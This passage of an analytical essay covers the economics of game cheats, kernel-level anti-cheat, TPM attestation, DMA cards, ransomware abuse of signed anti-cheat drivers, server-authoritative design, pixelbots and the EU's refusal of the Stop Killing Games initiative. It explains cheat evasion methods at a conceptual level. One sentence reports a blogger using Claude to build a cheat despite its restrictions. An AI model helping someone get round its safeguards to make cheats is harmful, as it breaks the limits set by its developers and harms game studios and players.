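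China and South Korea treat the sale of cheats as a crime. In 2021 Chinese police, working with Tencent, closed what they called the world's largest cheat operation, which had taken about $76 million in subscriptions. They arrested ten people and seized assets worth about $46 million, including luxury cars. Berlik repeats a claim that one supplier earned about $77 million in 2021 from a single game, which may be a garbled version of the same case. South Korean law provides for up to five years in prison, or a fine of up to 50 million won (roughly $40,000), for making or distributing unauthorised programs that interfere with a game. Chinese police could arrest the sellers and seize their assets, whereas a default judgment in California can be enforced only against assets within reach of US courts.

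### The evidence on cheats written with AI

Public evidence that anybody sells AI-written cheats is thin. *Доктор, я не вижу врагов сквозь стены!* (Antipov, November 2026) describes a blogger's attempt to build a cheat with Anthropic's model Claude despite its restrictions. This was one person's experiment, and a commercial cheat that has to evade detection for months is much harder to make. Sammy Hajhamid's Switch 2 exploit is a better-documented case of AI helping to break protection on a game device, but it targeted the console and was not a cheat.

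Takahashi (2026), in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*, reports Fiedler's warning that AI can now find the security bugs in game code. This is very plausible given what AI models can do elsewhere, but Fiedler was urging programmers to fix their code, not reporting a particular cheat. The "AI" in ChinaTechNews's report is mainly software that recognises opponents on the screen and aims at them. Such a cheat uses AI while the game is running, but AI did not necessarily write it.

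None of the judgments above concerned a cheat written with AI, and most involved events that predate capable coding agents. Sellers' silence about using AI is weak evidence of whether they use it, because customers care whether a cheat works and sellers gain little by explaining who wrote it.

### What cheaper reverse engineering would do to a seller

In the earlier cost model, an attacker pays C once to develop a break. A cheat seller pays again with each update. Let C now be the cost of one update and u the number of updates a month. F stands for fixed costs such as the website and legal risk, p for the monthly price, and s for what each customer costs the seller in payment fees, resellers' commission, support and refunds after bans. The seller breaks even with

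N = (u × C + F) / (p − s)

customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscription costs $40, each customer costs the seller $25, fixed costs are $3,000 a month, and the seller makes four updates a month at $5,000 each. The seller needs about 1,530 customers. If AI cuts the cost of an update to $500, about 330 are enough. Games with small audiences then become worth attacking. *Battlefield 1* had the weakest protection in the Birmingham tests, but the researchers could follow only three cheats for it, so weak protection alone does not seem to attract many sellers.

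If reverse engineering became 90% cheaper, the lowest price that a seller with 2,000 customers could sustain would fall by only about a quarter, from $36.50 to $27.50, because the seller would still have to cover refunds, commissions and legal risk.

The company can respond by releasing updates more often. To cost this seller as much as before, it would need forty updates a month instead of four, which is impractical by hand. Automatic rebuilding of the kind described in the 2025 talk makes that pace more realistic, and AI should also help.

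A more serious change would be customers using AI agents to make their own cheats. They would pay no subscription, need no reviews of sellers and be poor targets for lawsuits. Anti-cheat software that recognises known cheats would have no earlier copy to compare against, though players could still lose their accounts if the server detected implausible play. Sales of cheats might then fall while cheating rose, which would make market revenue a bad measure of the problem.

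The premium that sellers charge for cheats against strong anti-cheat software would be the most informative price for judging AI's effect. If AI makes difficult reverse engineering cheap, the price of a *Valorant* cheat should fall towards that of a *Counter-Strike 2* cheat, and the correlation of 0.95 should weaken. A fall in the lowest prices would be weak evidence, since the cheapest sites already charged around $15 a month in 2023. *Valorant* cheats should also work more than half the time, and cheats should return within hours of a patch instead of days.

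Prices for replacement accounts and spoofers are a useful comparison for cheat prices, although AI may also help to write spoofers. Cheaper reverse engineering does little to produce an aged account with a clean record. If cheats became cheaper and such accounts did not, the cause would more likely be a lower cost of writing cheats than a general loss of interest in cheating. Lawsuits could hide the effect for a while, because closing a few large vendors lets the others charge more. The Birmingham researchers published their price data, so anyone could repeat the survey at the sites that are still open.

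## Kernel-level anti-cheat

In the Birmingham tests, the strongest anti-cheat software ran in the kernel, and cheats for the games it protected cost the most. Studios run anti-cheat software in the kernel because a cheat with more control over the computer than the anti-cheat software can hide from it.

An ordinary program, such as a browser or a game, cannot look directly at the rest of the machine. To find out whether something is reading the game's memory, it must request that information from Windows, and code in the kernel supplies it. A cheat that gets into the kernel can falsify that information. Riot Games, which makes the shooter *Valorant* and the strategy game *League of Legends*, gave this reason in */dev/null* (2020) for building its own driver, a component that runs in the kernel, usually to operate a device such as a printer. Several other companies' anti-cheat products already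 included a driver.

### From the game's memory to the motherboard

Almost twenty years ago, cheaters could change values in a game's memory, and servers often accepted the result. Servers now check more, and anti-cheat software catches most cheats that insert code into the game. In Riot's PC games, such cheats accounted for under a tenth of the matches affected by cheaters, according to Koskinas's June 2026 article for Riot, *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*.

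Cheats that run in the kernel are now the most popular kind. Windows normally loads only drivers that carry a recognised digital signature, so cheat makers look for signed drivers with security flaws and use them to get into the kernel. Koskinas says there are hundreds of these drivers. Some come from defunct makers of keyboards and other accessories, and Microsoft cannot block them all without disabling devices that people still use.

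A cheater could load a flawed driver before starting the game, use it to get the cheat into the kernel, and then remove the driver, so that anti-cheat software started later would find nothing. Riot's driver, Vanguard, therefore starts with Windows. It keeps a list of drivers that cheaters often use and shuts itself down if one loads. If Vanguard is still running when the player opens the game, Riot concludes that none of the listed drivers has loaded since the computer started.

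Some cheaters responded by loading their code before Windows, which let them switch off Windows' protections as it started. Others bought hardware that uses direct memory access (DMA), which lets devices such as sound cards read memory without going through the processor. A DMA card in the gaming PC copies the game's memory to a second computer, which works out where the opponents are, so the gaming PC runs no cheat program for anti-cheat software to find.

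Studios responded by requiring protections that PC makers and Microsoft had already built. Secure Boot makes the computer check the signature on the Windows start-up program before running it. A memory management unit for devices (IOMMU) controls add-in cards' access to memory and can block a card from reading the game's data. A Windows feature checks kernel code before allowing it to run. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the motherboard or a function inside the processor, holds keys that Windows cannot read and can sign statements about what the computer has loaded.

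In 2025 Microsoft added a record of drivers to Windows that uses the TPM for attestation. The chip keeps a number r, and each time Windows loads a driver it replaces r with

r_new = H(r_old ‖ d).

Here d is a fingerprint of the driver, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H is a hash function, which reduces any data to a short value that nobody can work backwards from. After three drivers, the chip holds H(H(H(r₀ ‖ d₁) ‖ d₂) ‖ d₃). A cheater who got in through the second driver can delete it from the disk but cannot remove d₂ from the calculation, because until the computer restarts, the chip only allows further additions. Given a list of the drivers and a value of r signed by the chip, Riot can repeat the calculation and check whether the list is complete.

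A complete list can still include unsafe drivers. Riot has to know which ones have flaws, and a signed driver with an undiscovered flaw would pass. AI that finds flaws in compiled drivers could therefore help cheaters without breaking the attestation.

The record did allow Riot to stop running Vanguard all the time for some players. Since June 2026, players with all these protections switched on can have Vanguard start with the game, as PC Gamer's *You can finally turn Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat off* also reported. About 34% of weekly players qualified immediately. Around 3% had computers that could not support the protections, and the rest had not switched them all on.

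### Riot's figures

Riot and Electronic Arts (EA), the publisher of *Battlefield 6*, both report how much cheating remains despite their anti-cheat software. Outsiders cannot check the figures, and both companies lose players if people believe cheating is common.

*Vanguard x VALORANT*, a late 2024 article by Chavez, reports that Riot banned more than 3.6 million *Valorant* accounts for cheating in the game's first four years. The total is a poor measure of how well Vanguard works, since one persistent cheater can account for many bans. Chavez also wrote that Riot eventually reverses 4% of the bans because somebody had stolen the account, which would be about 144,000 accounts if that rate applied to the whole total.

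The share of matches with a cheater is a better measure. Riot brought Vanguard to *League of Legends* in 2024. By August it was finding cheats in one ranked game in 200, and the rate had fallen below 1% for the first time in nearly four years. Riot had changed its detection method at the same time, which complicates the comparison. But a better detector would normally find more cheaters, so the fall is fairly good evidence that cheating declined, unless many of the remaining cheaters had learned to avoid detection.

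At the end of 2024, Riot's staff went on holiday and stopped releasing updates. Koskinas reported in *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record* that the share of ranked *Valorant* games with a cheater briefly reached 10% in Brazil, and fell back below 1% worldwide once work resumed. Vanguard had the same access to players' computers throughout, so kernel access was evidently not enough without people who kept adding detections. However, most of the Brazilian cheats read the screen, which requires no access to the kernel.

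In June 2026 Riot said that about 0.7% of ranked PC matches across both games had a cheater. At that rate, a player has a roughly even chance of meeting at least one cheater in 100 matches.

### EA's figures

EA's anti-cheat software, Javelin, also runs in the kernel. EA_Leeuw, an EA community manager, reported in the post *Battlefield 6* that about 2% of matches in the week after launch had a cheater. EA_Leeuw argued that this rate matters more than the number of bans, because a ban often comes after the cheater has spoiled a match. According to EA's monthly report *Battlefield 6* (2026), the rate includes suspected as well as confirmed cheaters, and EA revises it as evidence comes in.

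| Date | Share of matches with a cheater | What EA reported |
|---|---|---|
| Week after launch, October 2025 | about 2% | 367,000 attempts blocked in the launch weekend |
| 31 December 2025 | 2.28% | first estimate was 3.09% |
| 31 January 2026 | 3.60% | better detection of six discreet cheats |
| 11 May 2026 | 5.61% | ranked play about to start |
| 19 May 2026 | 3.14% | new detections active for a week |
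| End of May 2026 | 5.09% | cheat makers faking a security chip |
| End of June 2026 | 6.59% | exceptions to the chip requirement still in force |

EA held back new detections until ranked play began on 12 May, and the rate fell by 44% in about a week. Cheat makers then switched to software that imitated a TPM, and by the end of the month they had undone almost four fifths of the improvement.

This was possible because EA had made exceptions for computers that failed the strict test. Some motherboards implemented the TPM standard incompletely, and EA did not want to lock out honest players. About 1.24% of active accounts relied on the exceptions, and EA said most of them were using the techniques to get around its checks. EA waited for manufacturers to correct their products and warned the affected players before it began strict enforcement on 28 August.

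The cheating rate nearly doubled between January and June, even though other numbers looked better. Javelin blocked 384,918 attempts in January and 226,592 in June, and EA said that 107 of the 112 cheat products and sellers it was following in June had reported failures, detection or downtime. The count of blocked attempts is nearly useless by itself, because it can fall when there are fewer cheaters, fewer players, or cheats that are harder to detect.

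In August EA found that part of the recent rise in the rate came from players reporting skilled opponents, especially vehicle crews, as cheaters. It now excludes players who are reported over a long period but trigger no other warning and pass manual review. PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* interprets EA's explanation of how it can estimate the number of cheaters it hasn't caught as a request for trust.

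Riot's 0.7% and EA's 6.59% are not directly comparable, because a larger match is more likely to include a cheater. If a share q of players cheat and they are spread evenly, the share of n-player matches with at least one cheater is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Riot's ranked matches have ten players, which makes q about 0.07%, or one player in 1,400. If every *Battlefield 6* match had 64 players, q would be about 0.11%, or one in 940. The companies also count suspects differently, so the data do not show that Vanguard works much better than Javelin. Still, at EA's June rate, a player had about an even chance of meeting a cheater within ten matches.

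### Cards that read the game from outside

DMA cards were the hardest problem for the kernel approach. On 18 December 2025, Riot Games disclosed that the IOMMU, the defence against them, did not start properly on some motherboards, even though they signalled to Windows that it had been active since power-on. For a short time, a card could write to memory unchecked, and a cheat could install itself before Windows or Vanguard was running.

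Riot called the discovery an achievement for the whole industry, and the claim has support from outside the company. ASUS, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock published security notices and released firmware updates. Sarvepalli's notice for CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, credits two Riot employees. It shows the centre had notified manufacturers by mid-August, four months before the announcement.

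Riot then refused to let some *Valorant* players start the game until they had updated their motherboard firmware. It applied the rule to players with suspicious hardware or unusual statistics, and considered extending it to everybody in the top ranks. Riot acknowledged that it doesn't necessarily suspect a restricted player of cheating. Players whose computers merely resemble a cheater's still have to change firmware settings, which many people find difficult.

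In May 2026 a Vanguard update stopped most of the DMA cards that were disguised as storage drives from working. *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (PC Gamer) reported that Riot congratulated the owners on their "brand new $6k paperweight". Some cheaters claimed that the cards stayed unusable outside the game unless they turned off the IOMMU or reinstalled Windows. *Riot responds to cheating claims about Vanguard blocking DMA devices* (Boukneter, 2026) reported that Riot had issued a clarification. If turning off the IOMMU did make the cards work again, Vanguard had blocked their access to memory without damaging them.

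Notebookcheck still objected that a game company should not disable a user's hardware remotely, and that a mistake could disable an innocent person's device. The objection has some merit even if the block is reversible. Koskinas admits that some widely used devices do not yet support the protection properly, so Riot cannot apply it to everyone.

These measures work by raising the cost for each cheater, as Microsoft tried to do with the Xbox One. Koskinas put a full DMA setup at more than $1,000 in early 2025 and wrote of a $6,000 card in 2026. Riot also bans a computer by the permanent key in its TPM. A separate TPM chip costs about $5 to replace, so Riot requires restricted players to use the TPM built into the processor. They can then escape a ban only by buying a new processor.

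### Sony's hidden software and borrowed drivers

People had reasons to distrust protection software with deep access before Vanguard existed. In October 2005, the Windows expert Mark Russinovich found a rootkit, software that hides itself and other programs from the computer's owner, during a routine scan. Felten and Halderman recount in *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security* how he traced it to a music CD from Sony BMG. The company's discs carried copy protection that installed itself when a customer played one on a PC.

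Attackers soon wrote malware that used Sony's software to hide. In *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, Halderman and Felten analysed the two systems that Sony BMG used, XCP and MediaMax, and found flaws that weakened the copy protection and put customers at risk. Sony BMG had shipped more than 12 million such discs and sold about 7 million, according to TV Technology's *Sony BMG compensates consumers for introducing security risks*. The company faced class actions and recalled millions of the discs. A 2007 settlement with the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, also required it to exchange discs and pay customers up to $150 for damage caused by trying to remove the software.

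Riot and EA tell players that they install a driver, which answers part of the complaint against Sony, but they cannot prevent criminals from misusing a flawed driver once it is public. In August 2022, Trend Micro's *Ransomware Actor Abuses Genshin Impact Anti-Cheat Driver to Kill Antivirus* described an attack in which criminals installed the game's driver on computers they had broken into. Windows accepted the driver's genuine signature, and the criminals used it to shut down antivirus software before encrypting the victim's files.

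The victims did not need to have the game installed. PC Gamer's *Ransomware abuses Genshin Impact's kernel mode anti-cheat to bypass antivirus protection* quotes Trend Micro's warning that the driver "cannot be erased once distributed". The game's developer, HoYoverse, promised a solution, but updating the game does not remove the copies of the old driver that criminals already have. This is a form of "break once, run everywhere", because an attacker can exploit one flaw in a signed driver on any Windows computer that still accepts it.

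*Interlock Ransomware* (Deveraturda, Betts and colleagues, 2026), a report for the security company Fortinet, analysed a gang that had attacked schools and universities in the United States and Britain. According to SC Media, the gang used a flaw in another game's anti-cheat driver to switch off security software. Beardslee (2026) identified the game as *Tower of Fantasy* and noted that the flaw's official severity rating was only moderate.

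Other gangs regularly find new flawed drivers to exploit. ESET (2026), a security company, found at least eight versions of one gang's tool for disabling security software, each using a different driver. The gang often began using newly published flaws within days. Infosecurity Magazine's *GentleKiller Framework Disables Victims' Security Software* reports that some versions carried names such as Valorant and FACEIT, another anti-cheat brand. These names were disguises and are not evidence of a flaw in Riot's driver.

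Cheat makers and ransomware gangs therefore both look for signed drivers with exploitable flaws. Studios add to the supply of signed drivers whenever they ship a new one, and they also spend much of their effort guarding against vulnerable ones. Koskinas estimates that nearly a third of Vanguard's functions deal with vulnerable drivers.

### Objections and the studios' replies

Players raised these risks when Vanguard appeared. secret.club's *Why anti-cheat software utilize kernel drivers* (2020) discussed a comment about why Riot should have more control over a computer than its owner uses from day to day. On privacy, Riot replied, largely correctly, that the driver gave it no new ability to spy, since an ordinary program running under a user's account can already read that user's files.

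A flaw in the kernel usually gives an attacker more than a flaw in an ordinary program does. Riot responded to that concern by raising its maximum reward for reporting flaws and letting players switch Vanguard off, according to TechPowerUp's *Valorant Anti-Cheat Software Can Now Be Turned Off*. In a reply reproduced on devtrackers.gg, Riot also said that the driver made no network connections until the player opened a game. EA's *Raising the Bar* (2026) states that Javelin runs only while a protected game is open and removes itself when the player uninstalls the last one.

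EA also claims a false positive rate below 1% without defining it. If it means that fewer than 1% of its bans are wrong, the number of people affected may be small. If it means that the software wrongly flags up to 1% of honest players, it could affect more than half a million of the 57 million people that Javelin covers. EA has an appeals process but keeps its details secret, so a player who loses an appeal has little information about the decision.

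Anti-cheat software causes problems for some players who neither cheat nor get accused of cheating. Players with disabilities may use programs that remap keys, and EA bans several of these because cheaters use them too, although it allows official adaptive controllers. Linux users can run many Windows games through software that imitates Windows, but that software has no Windows kernel for an anti-cheat driver to load into. A commenter on the forum Tildes was still bitter that Riot had "killed off" *League of Legends* on Linux. Attestation would not easily bring those players back. A studio could accept a Linux kernel with a signature it trusts, but many Linux users value being able to change the kernel themselves.

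The case for keeping all such software out of the kernel grew stronger in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Microsoft has since worked with antivirus makers on ways to run their products outside the kernel. Chavez predicted that kernel anti-cheat would become unnecessary if Windows kept improving its own protections. Riot's on-demand mode is only a partial step, since the driver still runs in the kernel while somebody is playing.

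### What cheap reverse engineering would weaken

Studios keep their detection methods secret, and much of that secrecy depends on code that is hard to read. Riot also delays many bans so that cheat makers cannot immediately see whether a change worked. As a hypothetical example, suppose a seller needs five attempts to find out what gave a cheat away and each ban takes two weeks to arrive, so the search takes ten weeks. If an AI agent could find the check in Vanguard's code in three days, the delay would protect much less. It would still protect any check that runs on Riot's servers.

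The same tools would help people who want to audit the software. Few outsiders have the skill and time to check claims such as "no network connections until the player opens a game" against the code. Russinovich discovered Sony's rootkit because he had both. With AI tools, consumer groups or university researchers could examine each new version of a driver, and might find flaws before a ransomware gang does. A studio that makes its driver harder to read to hinder cheat makers also hinders these auditors. A partial reading would probably help auditors less than cheat makers, because an auditor has to establish that nothing harmful is there, while a cheat maker only needs to find one way past the driver.

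Koskinas reported that coding agents were letting more people make their own cheats, many of them unique to one user, and that Riot had identified more separate cheats than ever. This is the best public sign so far that customers can do without cheat sellers. Riot has an interest in telling would-be cheaters that Vanguard will catch them anyway, and Koskinas did not explain how the company knows that AI wrote a particular cheat. His account of the defence is plausible, though. He says Riot looks for the few ways a cheat can enter the kernel, so it doesn't need an earlier copy of each cheat.

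A cheat maker who understands every line of Vanguard still cannot forge an attestation statement, because the signing key is kept inside the chip. EA's trouble in May came from accepting computers without a valid statement, and Riot's in 2025 came from motherboards that reported a protection as active when they had not started it. AI could help find more mistakes of both kinds. Researchers have also published attacks on the hardware itself, including one from the Technical University of Berlin in 2023 that extracted secrets from the TPM inside AMD processors by disturbing their power supply. But each key identifies one computer, so if a seller gave a stolen key to a thousand customers, the studio would see the same key on a thousand computers and could ban it.

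As AI makes cheats easier to write, studios will probably rely more on attestation and less on recognising known cheats. That would put more pressure on players to use recent computers with approved settings, and make it harder for them to control their own operating systems.

Attestation also doesn't cover what happens outside the computer. Pixelbots are cheats that recognise opponents from the screen image alone, and more elaborate versions send the mouse movements from a separate device. Koskinas named pixelbots as Riot's next priority. A cheater who runs one on separate equipment could pass every check on the gaming PC, and Riot would then have to judge from how the person plays.

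## Game servers that keep the important decisions

Anti-cheat drivers and attestation try to establish that a player's computer has not been tampered with. A studio can also limit the damage a tampered computer does by giving the server authority over the match. An attacker can then only send messages to the part of the program on the server and watch the replies. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can limit attackers this way for every program.

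### From the click to the hit

Suppose a player in an online shooter fires at an opponent. The player's client tells the server where the player was looking, which keys were down and when the click came, but not whether the shot hit. The server, which runs its own copy of the match, checks that the player is alive, has a loaded weapon and isn't firing faster than the weapon allows. Then it works out the line of fire and tests whether it meets an opponent.

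By the time the server checks a shot, the opponent has moved. If the shooter's picture was 60 milliseconds old and the opponent runs at five metres a second, the opponent is 30 centimetres further on and a well-aimed shot would miss. Many servers therefore keep a short history of positions and test the shot against what the shooter saw. The server then subtracts any damage and sends each client the result, ideally limited to what that player is allowed to know.

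Waiting for the server would make the game feel sluggish, so the client moves the player's character at once and corrects what it shows if the server's result differs. To do this, the client needs a working copy of many of the server's rules.

Under this design a cheat cannot give its user unlimited ammunition or a jump across the map. It can change the numbers in the client's memory, but the change appears only on the cheater's own screen. A cheat can still send better inputs than the player could produce, as an aimbot does, and read anything the server has sent, as a wallhack does. It can also exploit mistakes in the server's checks, and AI that reads the client's code quickly could help an attacker work out which messages to try.

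Some games leave part of the calculation to the client to save money or time. *Server-Side Verification Of Client Behavior In Online Games* (Bethea, Cochran and Reiter, 2011) proposes a way to check such clients afterwards. The method analyses the genuine client program to find what each message implies about the client's hidden state, then looks for contradictions. A contradiction means that no genuine client could have sent those messages, so the client must have been modified. The method doesn't detect perfect aim, because a person could in principle have moved the mouse that way.

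### Hiding opponents until they matter

Riot had already dealt with wallhacks in *League of Legends*, where the server withholds an opponent's position until the opponent should appear on the player's screen. In an article for Riot, Paul Chamberlain, who led the anti-cheat work on *Valorant*, described how he brought the idea to a three-dimensional shooter.

His first prototype drew a straight line from each player's viewpoint to the centre of every opponent and object, and stopped sending updates about anything behind a wall. This worked, but an opponent whose shoulder showed round a corner stayed invisible until the middle of the body appeared. Drawing ten lines instead of one still missed some cases, and required more than 350 checks of ten lines each for every update. At the 128 updates a second that Riot had promised, that is nearly 450,000 lines a second for one match. The prototype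 had doubled the time the server needed for each update, which in effect halved the rate to 64.

Chamberlain solved this with a technique from computer graphics. Before the game ships, Riot divides each map into small cells and records in a table which cells are visible from which others. During a match, the server only has to look up two cells in the table. Two cells count as visible to each other if a clear line connects any part of one to any part of the other, so the table errs toward showing too much. The system now takes less than 2% of the server's time and saves some network traffic because the server sends fewer updates.

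The remaining weakness comes from network delay. If the server waited until an opponent was in view, the opponent would appear out of nowhere on a slow connection. It therefore enlarges each opponent's outline in the direction of movement by

distance = speed × look-ahead time,

and chooses a look-ahead longer than the expected delay. With a look-ahead of 100 milliseconds, an opponent running at five metres a second counts as visible half a metre early. A wallhack can show that opponent a tenth of a second too soon, plus whatever the generous cells add. That is enough to help someone who is already aiming at the corner, but it no longer reveals where the other team is gathering.

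PC Gamer's *Valorant's war against cheaters escalates as aimbots and wallhacks appear* covered cheats in use while the game was still in testing. Chamberlain wrote that Riot's system drastically cuts the time for which clients know opponents' positions. Riot measures that time in real matches, but he gives no figure. The system also required extra engineering work. Characters turned invisible for a moment or appeared in the wrong pose because the client had missed events while they were hidden, so the team built a common system to bring the client up to date. Chamberlain credits the success to starting early, so adding the same protection to a finished game would probably be much harder.

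Strategy games were more exposed. Many of them send only players' commands over the network and have every machine calculate the whole battle, which saves traffic when there are hundreds of units. The "fog of war" over unexplored ground therefore only hides information that the machine already has. *OpenConflict*, a 2011 Stanford University paper by Bursztein, Hamburg and colleagues, demonstrated this with a program that lifted the fog by reading the game's memory. Because the program changed nothing, nobody could detect it remotely.

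Their answer was to divide the information among the players' machines using cryptography, with no need for a trusted server to hold it all. A standard method shows how two players can compare positions without revealing them. Anna has a list of squares x that she can see, and Ben has a list of squares y where his units stand. Each picks a secret number, a and b, and H turns a square into a large number in a suitable mathematical group. The exchange goes as follows:

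- Anna sends H(x)^a for each square she can see.
- Ben raises each of these to the power b and returns H(x)^(ab). He also sends H(y)^b for each of his units.
- Anna raises Ben's second list to the power a, which gives H(y)^(ab), and looks for matches.

A match means one of Ben's units is on a square Anna can see. The other values look random to her, and Ben learns only how many squares she queried. Anna's machine could still query squares she can't see, so a complete system also needs a way to check her queries.

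*Openconflict preventing real time map hacks in online games*, by Bursztein, Lagarenne and Hamburg, used 1,000 replays of *StarCraft II* matches between experts to estimate the load. According to its summary, the extra delay was too short for a person to perceive. That seems sound for strategy games, which tolerate more delay than shooters, but the study does not show how the system would perform with poor connections and millions of customers. *Cheat-Proof Playout for Centralized and Peer-to-Peer Gaming* addressed a different cheat, in which a player waits to see the others' moves before choosing one. Its first protocol provably prevented this but slowed the game, and a second recovered most of the speed.

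A studio could go further and run the whole game on its own machines, sending the player only video. The player would then have no game code to decompile and no hidden positions to read. But the studio would have to pay for a graphics processor for every active player, and every mouse movement would have to reach the data centre before the picture changed. Google tried selling games this way with Stadia, which it closed in January 2023.

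### Real and nominal dependence

Many games won't run without an internet connection, and the buyer usually can't tell whether the server runs any part of the game. In some games, including those with Denuvo's online checks, the server only checks that the buyer has paid.

Blizzard's *Diablo III*, released in May 2012, depended on its servers to control the monsters, decide the fights and generate the treasure, even for someone playing alone. Blizzard had a commercial reason for this, because it planned to let players sell items to one another for real money, and forged items had plagued the previous game. Pirates could not get *Diablo III* to work by removing a check. They needed a new server, and hobbyists who tried to write one spent years on it. So many paying customers connected on the first night that the servers turned people away, including those who meant to play alone.

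Even this dependence was Blizzard's choice, since the console version of *Diablo III* it released in 2013 could be played offline, with the customer's machine doing the server's work.

*SimCity* came out in March 2013, and its servers also failed at launch. Lucy Bradshaw, who ran the studio Maxis, said the game did a significant share of its calculations on the servers and could not work offline without a great deal of engineering. Within about ten days, a player had altered the game to keep running without a connection. The servers handled saved cities and trade between neighbouring ones, but each player's PC simulated the city. Bradshaw then acknowledged that Maxis could have built an offline mode but had decided against it because it did not fit the studio's vision. Maxis released one a year later.

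Bradshaw's first statement was partly right, since Maxis said the official offline mode took more than six months to build. The player's version showed only that the simulation could run without the server, and it lacked the features that needed one. Still, Maxis and its owner EA had an interest in claiming that the game needed a server, because such games are hard to pirate. Faster reverse engineering with AI should make these claims easier to test. An outsider who reads the client's code with an AI tool could often establish within days whether it contains the simulation.

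### Rebuilding a server from outside

Even when a game relies on its server for important functions, an attacker or a fan can try to write a replacement. The best-known legal case concerns bnetd, a free substitute for Battle.net, the service Blizzard ran for games such as *StarCraft*. Volunteers worked out the messages the games exchanged with Battle.net and wrote a server that answered them. They had fairly little to rebuild, because in most of these games the players' machines ran the match among themselves, while Battle.net connected players and checked that their copies were genuine.

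Blizzard sued, and in 2005 a US federal appeals court ruled in its favour. The court enforced the licence terms the volunteers had agreed to, which forbade reverse engineering. It also refused them section 1201's exemption for interoperability, largely because bnetd did not check for genuine copies and so let people play pirated ones. EU law is less favourable to publishers on licence terms, because it gives lawful buyers of a program some rights that a contract cannot remove.

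Fans who recreated the *World of Warcraft* server faced a much larger job, because it runs an entire world. They had to infer how monsters behave and how often each item appears. They did this well enough that one fan-run server, Nostalrius, had about 150,000 active players when Blizzard's legal threats closed it in 2016. Blizzard released its own version of the old game three years later. The original server remained secure, because nobody can use a copied server to create gold in an official account. Server authority protects a company's own game world very well but is less effective at stopping others from recreating the game.

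No published study appears to measure how much AI shortens this work. It probably shortens some parts a lot. The client contains the maps, the format of the messages and the rules it uses to predict the server's decisions, and an AI agent can read all of these and write matching server code. It can't recover a rule that exists only on the server, except by observing its effects. Suppose a monster drops a rare sword with probability p, and a fan wants to know p to within e, with 95% confidence. The number of kills needed is about

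n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

Measuring a 1% drop chance to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 kills, and better code analysis doesn't reduce that number. Automated players could make the kills, but only while the official server is open. Fans who start after it closes have only the recordings that somebody happened to make.

### Cheats that only watch the screen

No server design stops a pixelbot, a cheat that reads the screen image and moves the mouse, from working, because the server receives ordinary inputs from it. A pixelbot needs no knowledge of the game's code, so obfuscation doesn't hinder it and cheaper reverse engineering helps it little. Cheaper image recognition does help it, and so would AI models that can operate a computer from its screen.

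A server that enforces every rule perfectly will also let through automated players, or bots, because all their actions are legal moves. In online role-playing games, bots repeat profitable tasks day and night and their operators sell the proceeds for real money, which drives up prices for everyone else.

The company then has to judge from players' behaviour whether they are cheating. A cheat that aims in ten milliseconds is easy to identify, since people need around 200 to react to what they see. The seller can make the cheat look like a good player by adding a delay and some errors. But this also limits the harm, because the cheater has to give up most of the advantage to stay within the human range.

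When cheaters are rare, even a fairly accurate statistical detector can flag more innocent players than cheaters. Riot's figures for June imply about one cheater in every 1,400 players. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of cheaters and wrongly flags one honest player in 1,000. Out of 1.4 million players, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 cheaters and about 1,400 honest people, so three in five of those flagged would be innocent. For only 1% of them to be innocent, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest player in 150,000. Watching more matches helps less than one might expect, because an unusually skilled player is unusual in every match. EA ran into this when players kept reporting skilled vehicle crews in *Battlefield 6*.

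In *Counter-Strike*, Valve used a machine-learning system to submit suspected cheaters for review and let experienced players decide each case from recordings. Valve programmer John McDonald said in a 2018 talk that these reviewers convicted in 80 to 95% of the cases the system submitted, but in only 15 to 30% of those that came from players' reports. This is good evidence that the system was better than opponents at picking suspects. It doesn't establish how many convictions were correct, because the reviewers were judging from the same recordings and could also mistake skill for cheating.

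Companies that sell behavioural detection, such as Anybrain, benefit if studios believe that other software can no longer detect cheats, so their accuracy figures deserve the same caution as Riot's and EA's.

### Games that stop when the servers close

Server authority also hurts honest buyers when the company switches the server off. Ubisoft closed the servers of its racing game *The Crew* in spring 2024, and nobody who had bought it could play it any more, even alone. The shutdown prompted the YouTuber Ross Scott to start the Stop Killing Games campaign. It also led to a lawsuit by the French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir, according to *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026). Fans released a replacement server in September 2025. Ubisoft promised offline modes for the two sequels, according to USC's *European Stop Killing Games Initiative Challenges Game*, so it evidently thought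 they could run without its servers.

The campaign used the European citizens' initiative, a procedure that requires the European Commission to answer a petition with a million valid signatures. The European Commission (2026) counted over 1.29 million. The organisers asked for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable when support ends. They did not ask publishers to keep paying for servers or to give up their copyrights, and they told the Commission that their request covered only future games.

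On 16 June 2026 the European Commission refused. Its *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens’ Initiative* (2026) calls such a duty disproportionate. It says the duty might interfere with copyright and with licences for music or brands, force companies to disclose trade secrets such as server and anti-cheat code, impose costs on an industry that was laying off staff, and expose players of unsupported games to security risks. Publishers' associations, whose members would bear the cost of the law, had made many of these arguments.

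The objections are strongest for games like *World of Warcraft*, whose servers contain most of the game. They are much weaker for single-player games that connect only to confirm the purchase, because an offline patch would reveal no server code. Consumer organisations told the Commission that such games could easily remain functional. The Commission itself described the difference, but its refusal covers both kinds. It also found that few publishers keep closed games playable, and that fans do so more often, by reverse engineering or running their own servers. Its data on closures came from a list that the campaign maintains, which may overstate the problem, though individual shutdowns are easy to confirm.

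The Commission pointed to refunds under existing law instead of proposing a new duty. If a customer pays €60 in advance for five years and the company stops after four, the company owes €12. Most games promise no particular period, so the refund depends on how long the buyer could reasonably expect the game to last. The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on how to determine that period. Few people will go to court over part of the price of an old game, so the right will probably matter mainly when consumer groups enforce it. The Commission also promised to begin talks by the end of 2026 on a voluntary code of conduct for closing games, and to report by then on how the refund rules apply.

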